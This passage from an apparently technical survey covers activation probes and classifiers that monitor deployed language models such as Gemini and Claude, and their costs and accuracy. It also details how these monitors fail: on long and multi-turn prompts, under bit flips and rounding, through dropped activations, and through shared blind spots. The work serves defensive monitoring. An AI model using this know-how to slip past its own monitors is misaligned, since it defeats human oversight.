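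The word "backup" may suggest too much. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts don't switch on after damage. They were already working against the signal, and removing the signal releases them. The researchers varied the strength $\lambda$ of a signal that helps four models judge whether a statement is true, from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a later neuron $r$ then followed a straight line:

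$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

If $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$, the neuron contributes −2 in normal use and +1 when the signal is neutral. An ablation compares only these two points, so the neuron seems to start compensating for the lost signal, although its response to the signal never changed. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had contributions that varied linearly with the signal in this way, and 52 of those worked against it. All 81 have outputs related to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other components.

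The experiments by Gong and colleagues don't rule this out. When they removed the three heads and held the compensating heads at their original outputs, performance fell sharply. That would happen if the compensating heads were backups that could no longer take over, but also if they normally counteracted the three heads and continued to do so at full strength after the removal.

Ahmad and colleagues also found that one or two neurons in each model carried much of the true-or-false judgement. Reversing their signal removed 53% to 57% of the model's margin between the right and wrong answer. Deleting the signal would presumably remove less. Both a monitor and an attacker could use such neurons, as they could the refusal direction.

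If a monitored component fails, the rest of the model may preserve much of the behaviour through self-repair, but this does not restore the monitor's reading. Searches for places to monitor should therefore ablate groups of components as well as single ones, and monitors should also cover the components that compensate.

Self-repair may not help against a bit flip either. Ablation removes a signal or replaces it with an ordinary value, while a flip can multiply a number by 65,536. Ahmad and colleagues found that the straight-line response levels off once the signal goes beyond full reversal, so their result gives no reason to expect proportionate compensation for an error that large.

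### Refusal and monitors under faults

The fault-injection studies above measured answer accuracy, text quality, and crashes. None measured whether a damaged model still refuses harmful requests, or whether a monitor still recognises them. Accuracy is a poor substitute because a model that stops refusing may still answer every science question correctly, and averages over random places in a model hide the loss of a small component.

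*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) summarises evidence that safety behaviour can weaken under noise, reduced numerical precision or hardware faults, including a study in which fault injection connected with quantization weakened it. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) examines the facts a model makes up after multiple bits flip in its weights. There appears to be no published test of monitors under hardware faults, although ordinary numerical noise poses a related problem for probes.

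Refusal may be sensitive to faults, because a model often commits to refusing or helping in its first few words, and Huang and colleagues found that activation faults did the most harm at the first token. But a refusal may be easier to preserve than a correct answer, because the model has many ways to word it.

A direct test would flip the same bits while a model handles matched harmful and harmless requests, and record both the model's answer and the monitor's verdict. The main measure would be how often the model complies with a harmful request and the monitor misses it. Suppose faults make the model comply in 2% of trials and make the monitor fail in 3%. If these failures were independent, they would coincide in 0.06% of trials. A joint rate near 2% would mean that almost every fault that breaks the refusal also makes the monitor fail, and that the monitor needs to read from a different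 part of the model.

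## How monitors are attached to deployed models

A probe that does well in an experiment may fail on live traffic. Real prompts can be far longer than the training examples, and one machine handles many users' requests together. Nearly every request is harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Google has nonetheless put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini, and Anthropic has run one on a month of Claude traffic.

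### Reading Gemini's prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because they resemble legitimate security work. The probes read only the prompt, at a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A probe gives each token a score, and the system has to turn those scores into one verdict. Suppose a malicious request takes up 10 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt. If those tokens score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.94, and a probe with a threshold of 0 raises no alarm. Taking the highest single score would catch the request, but a harmless prompt with one stray token at 8 would then set off the alarm too. A *max of rolling means* averages every run of 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result, which is 5 for the malicious prompt and −0.1 for the harmless one. The probe that the team selected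 does this with learned weights:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is a weight computed from the same token's activation.

The team trained most of the probes on short prompts, because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. The team then tested the probes on prompts padded with code, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens in the harmless set. The table compares four of these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

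| Classifier | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% |
| Attention probe, weighted average of all tokens | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% |
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% |
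| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% |

Length alone made the probes that average over the whole prompt fail, and a better way of combining scores mostly fixed this. Conversations that become malicious over several turns remained a problem. The selected probe missed about twice as many of them as Flash did, perhaps because the training data contained only 41 such conversations. The moving-average probe missed few but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

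### Accuracy against cost

The team chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. On the test data, this error was 2.64% for the selected probe, 2.04% for Flash, 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. The paper's text describes another probe as better than all the language models, but its table gives that probe an error of 2.50%. The probes are slightly less accurate than the best language-model classifiers, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. McKenzie and colleagues found that their high-stakes probes performed about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors, using about a millionth of the computation.

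The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, which is too many to block. A *cascade* deals with this by using the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and sending the other prompts to a language model. When Flash was the language model and handled fewer than 10% of prompts, the cascade had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error overlap.

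A threshold chosen in advance may also stop working once the traffic changes. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) used 100 harmless examples to set a threshold for a probe on a language-model agent, aiming to keep false alarms below 10%. The rate on the test data was 18.67%. Developers therefore need to keep measuring false alarms after deployment.

### Anthropic's reuse of activations

Anthropic had been protecting its models with separate classifiers, which are language models trained to spot dangerous requests. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested replacements meant to use less compute. These were linear probes and a copy of the main model's last layer, retrained as a classifier. The task was to detect prompts that ask for help with biological weapons.

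A probe with a moving average performed better than a separate classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the main model, and worse than one that uses 9%. The retrained layer performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25%. Anthropic keeps the actual compute use of its own methods confidential, but gives illustrative figures of 0.1% for the probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer. Retraining up to 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one, which suggests that the main model had already computed most of what the classifier needed.

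The successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also monitors the answer while the model writes it. This makes training harder, because each label applies to a whole conversation and the harm may appear only near the end. Two conversations can open with the same harmless words and have different labels, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that opening. The team instead weighted the error at each token $t$ by

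$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens that the probe rates as harmless get almost no weight, so it can rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm gets a high weight and a large penalty.

In the finished system, a linear probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic tested the system alongside normal service on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. An earlier version with two separate classifiers and no probe flagged slightly fewer (0.036%) but needed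 about eight times as much computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% more computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the cyber safeguards of Claude Opus 5 use the same two-stage design.

### Matching activations to requests

Serving software usually processes several requests at once using *continuous batching*, in which each pass through the model combines tokens from whichever requests are ready. It may also split a long prompt over several passes. A hook on a layer therefore receives one table with a row for each token and no fixed link between rows and users. Khatri (2026) addresses this problem in *Undercurrent*, a paper on an open-source library for running probes inside serving software.

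Suppose the server has processed four of the eight tokens in request A's prompt. Request B is partway through its answer, and request C arrives after the first pass.

| Row | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, prompt token 5 | A, answer token 1 |
| 1 | A, prompt token 6 | B, answer token 4 |
| 2 | A, prompt token 7 | C, prompt token 1 |
| 3 | A, prompt token 8 | C, prompt token 2 |
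| 4 | B, answer token 3 | C, prompt token 3 |

A monitor that kept reading row 4 as request B would judge B by C's prompt. Undercurrent recomputes which rows belong to which request in every pass. If a request's rows start at row $o$ and the server has already processed $c$ of its tokens, row $o + \ell$ holds the token at position $c + \ell$, counting from zero. The token belongs to the answer if $c + \ell$ is at least the length of the prompt.

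Even with the right row, a hook can read the wrong quantity. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, the layers of Llama-type models return the feed-forward output and the residual stream separately, and the next layer adds them together. A simple hook reads only the feed-forward output. A probe trained on the residual stream would run on this output without an error, but its scores would mean little. Undercurrent adds the two values and stops with an error if a layer's output has an unfamiliar form.

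### Stopping an answer or recording it

An *inline* probe runs as part of generation. The model waits for the probe's result before continuing, so the probe can stop the answer, but every reading adds delay. If the probe reads $m$ activations per token, and each takes time $t_c$ to copy and $t_p$ to score, the delay is about $m(t_c + t_p)$ per token. In Khatri's test, eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds to a step of about 47 milliseconds, or 2.7%.

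That test used GPT-2 on a laptop processor. Each step is much shorter on a graphics processor, so the same delay would be a larger share of it, but Khatri hasn't measured this. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports a partial measurement for a 7B model. Copying one layer's activations caused no measurable delay with a single request and a 0.067% delay with eight, not counting the time to run the probe.

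In vLLM, an answer usually continues for at least one more token after an inline probe raises an alarm, because vLLM schedules a whole pass before it checks for cancelled requests. If the server waits for a slow probe, every request in the batch waits too. Operators can set a time limit, but they then have to choose whether an answer continues unchecked or stops when the probe exceeds it. Stopping it cuts off harmless answers whenever the probe is slow.

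An *asynchronous* probe gets copies of the activations through a queue and scores them while the model keeps generating. Its verdicts can go to a log or a human reviewer, but they can't stop the answer, and the probe can fall behind. Khatri tested a probe that took about twice as long per activation as the model took per token, with room for four activations in the queue. The system discarded about half of the 1,008 activations. When Khatri made the model wait for space in the queue instead, the system discarded none, but generation slowed by 53%. Readers of the log also need the number of discarded activations, because a missing alarm may mean that the probe never received the activation.

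Developers can use both real-time and offline monitoring for different purposes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes real-time classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity in released models, and offline monitoring of most agents the company uses internally.

### Experts on different machines

Large mixture-of-experts models often spread their experts over several machines. None of these sources measures how this affects a monitor. Khatri validated Undercurrent on vLLM only with one worker process running the model, and by default Undercurrent does not run with more.

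In a mixture-of-experts model, a probe on the residual stream would probably need few changes, because the experts' outputs return to the stream after each layer. A probe inside an expert would be harder to run. The expert's machine receives scattered tokens from many requests, so each token would need a label identifying its request and position. A monitor that combined readings from several experts would also have to gather them over the network and wait for the slowest machine.

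### Small numerical differences

Even a correctly attached probe receives slightly different numbers from those it was trained on. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because the 0.4 is rounded away each time. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The batch size can change the order of additions inside a model, and different number formats round differently.

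In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three dense models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative, or recognised spam. Khatri then applied each probe, without retraining, to runs with other batch sizes and number formats. Accuracy at the last token of the prompt changed by at most 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 such transfers, and didn't change at all in 74% of them.

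Results were less stable once the models began generating text. The table compares pairs of runs on the same inputs. "Same text" means the two runs had the same token at each of the four positions Khatri recorded.

| Token the probe read | Verdicts changed, same text | Verdicts changed, different text | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th generated | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
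| 10th generated | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

A probe's verdict is stable when its input is the same, but the text the model generates can change. Two possible next tokens often have almost equal scores, so a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. In the bfloat16 format, changing only the batch size changed the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and by the 20th token a quarter of the paired answers differed. The same change altered only 0.14% of the probes' verdicts at the prompt. When the generated texts differ, two different verdicts may each be right for their own text.

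Average accuracy hides most of these changes. If 15 of 1,000 verdicts go from right to wrong and 12 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 0.3 points although 27 verdicts have changed. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts one by one. Because of the same instability, running a prompt again to investigate an alarm may produce a different answer, so it is safer to save the original text and run the model over that.

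The study used fairly easy tasks and batches of at most 16 requests. Safety probes usually have to raise very few false alarms and handle harder cases, where more scores lie close to the threshold. In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding might also change which of two experts with nearly equal scores is selected, but the study included no such models.

The combination of Gemma 3 4B and the float16 format failed completely. Some of the model's activations are too large for the format, and 80% of the stored arrays contained invalid values. In standard computer arithmetic, an invalid value never counts as greater than a threshold, so a monitor that doesn't check for invalid values separately would never raise an alarm on them.

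### Combining monitors

Reading more layers can improve a probe. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information from a model. They set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of the attempts, and every version with fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe still takes little compute. By the paper's formula, it needs about $2Ld$ operations per token for a model with $L$ layers of width $d$, or about 670,000 for Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. A separate 4B classifier needs about 8 billion operations per token.

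Combining a probe with a separate classifier helped more. The all-layer probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a weighted average of their scores did much better than either alone. It also beat a combination of two separate classifiers. The team chose the weights on the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe probably added more new information than a second classifier would.

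A simple calculation shows why this matters. The figures are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose two monitors each miss a share $m = 10\%$ of harmful requests, and an alarm from either one stops the answer. If the correlation between their misses is $\varphi$, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \varphi\, m(1-m).$$

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both monitors |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
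| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% |
| 1 (identical) | 10.0% |

The first monitor misses ten of every hundred harmful requests. With a correlation of 0.8, the second catches fewer than two of those ten. It also adds false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, the pair can flag up to 2%.

A simple cascade, where the second monitor judges only what the first one flags, raises fewer false alarms than either monitor alone but misses more harmful requests. If a probe flags 5% of harmless requests and a classifier flags 1%, and these errors are independent, the cascade flags 0.05%. But a harmful request gets through if either monitor misses it. If the probe misses 2% and the classifier misses 10%, independently, the cascade misses 11.8%. Developers therefore set the first threshold low, so that the probe misses very little. In their 2025 tests, Cunningham and colleagues found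 that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone. They think this is because the two stages made different errors, so the first stage removed many of the second's false alarms and few of its correct detections.

Probes on different layers of one model are unlikely to fail independently, because they read the same residual stream and share the common-cause failures described earlier. A separate classifier has its own activations, but it can still miss the same inputs as a probe if the two were trained on similar data. Anthropic trained its probe and its separate classifiers on the same kind of data, so all of them could miss an unfamiliar type of harmful request.

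A probe can also read a different model from the one that writes the answer. The interpretability company Goodfire built such a system for the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal information in text. Goodfire reports that probes on a small "sidecar" model scored 96%, compared with 51% when the same model judged the text directly, and cost 10 to 500 times less than common language-model judges. This arrangement works with a main model of any architecture because the sidecar needs only the text. For the same reason, it can't detect anything that the main model computes but doesn't write down.
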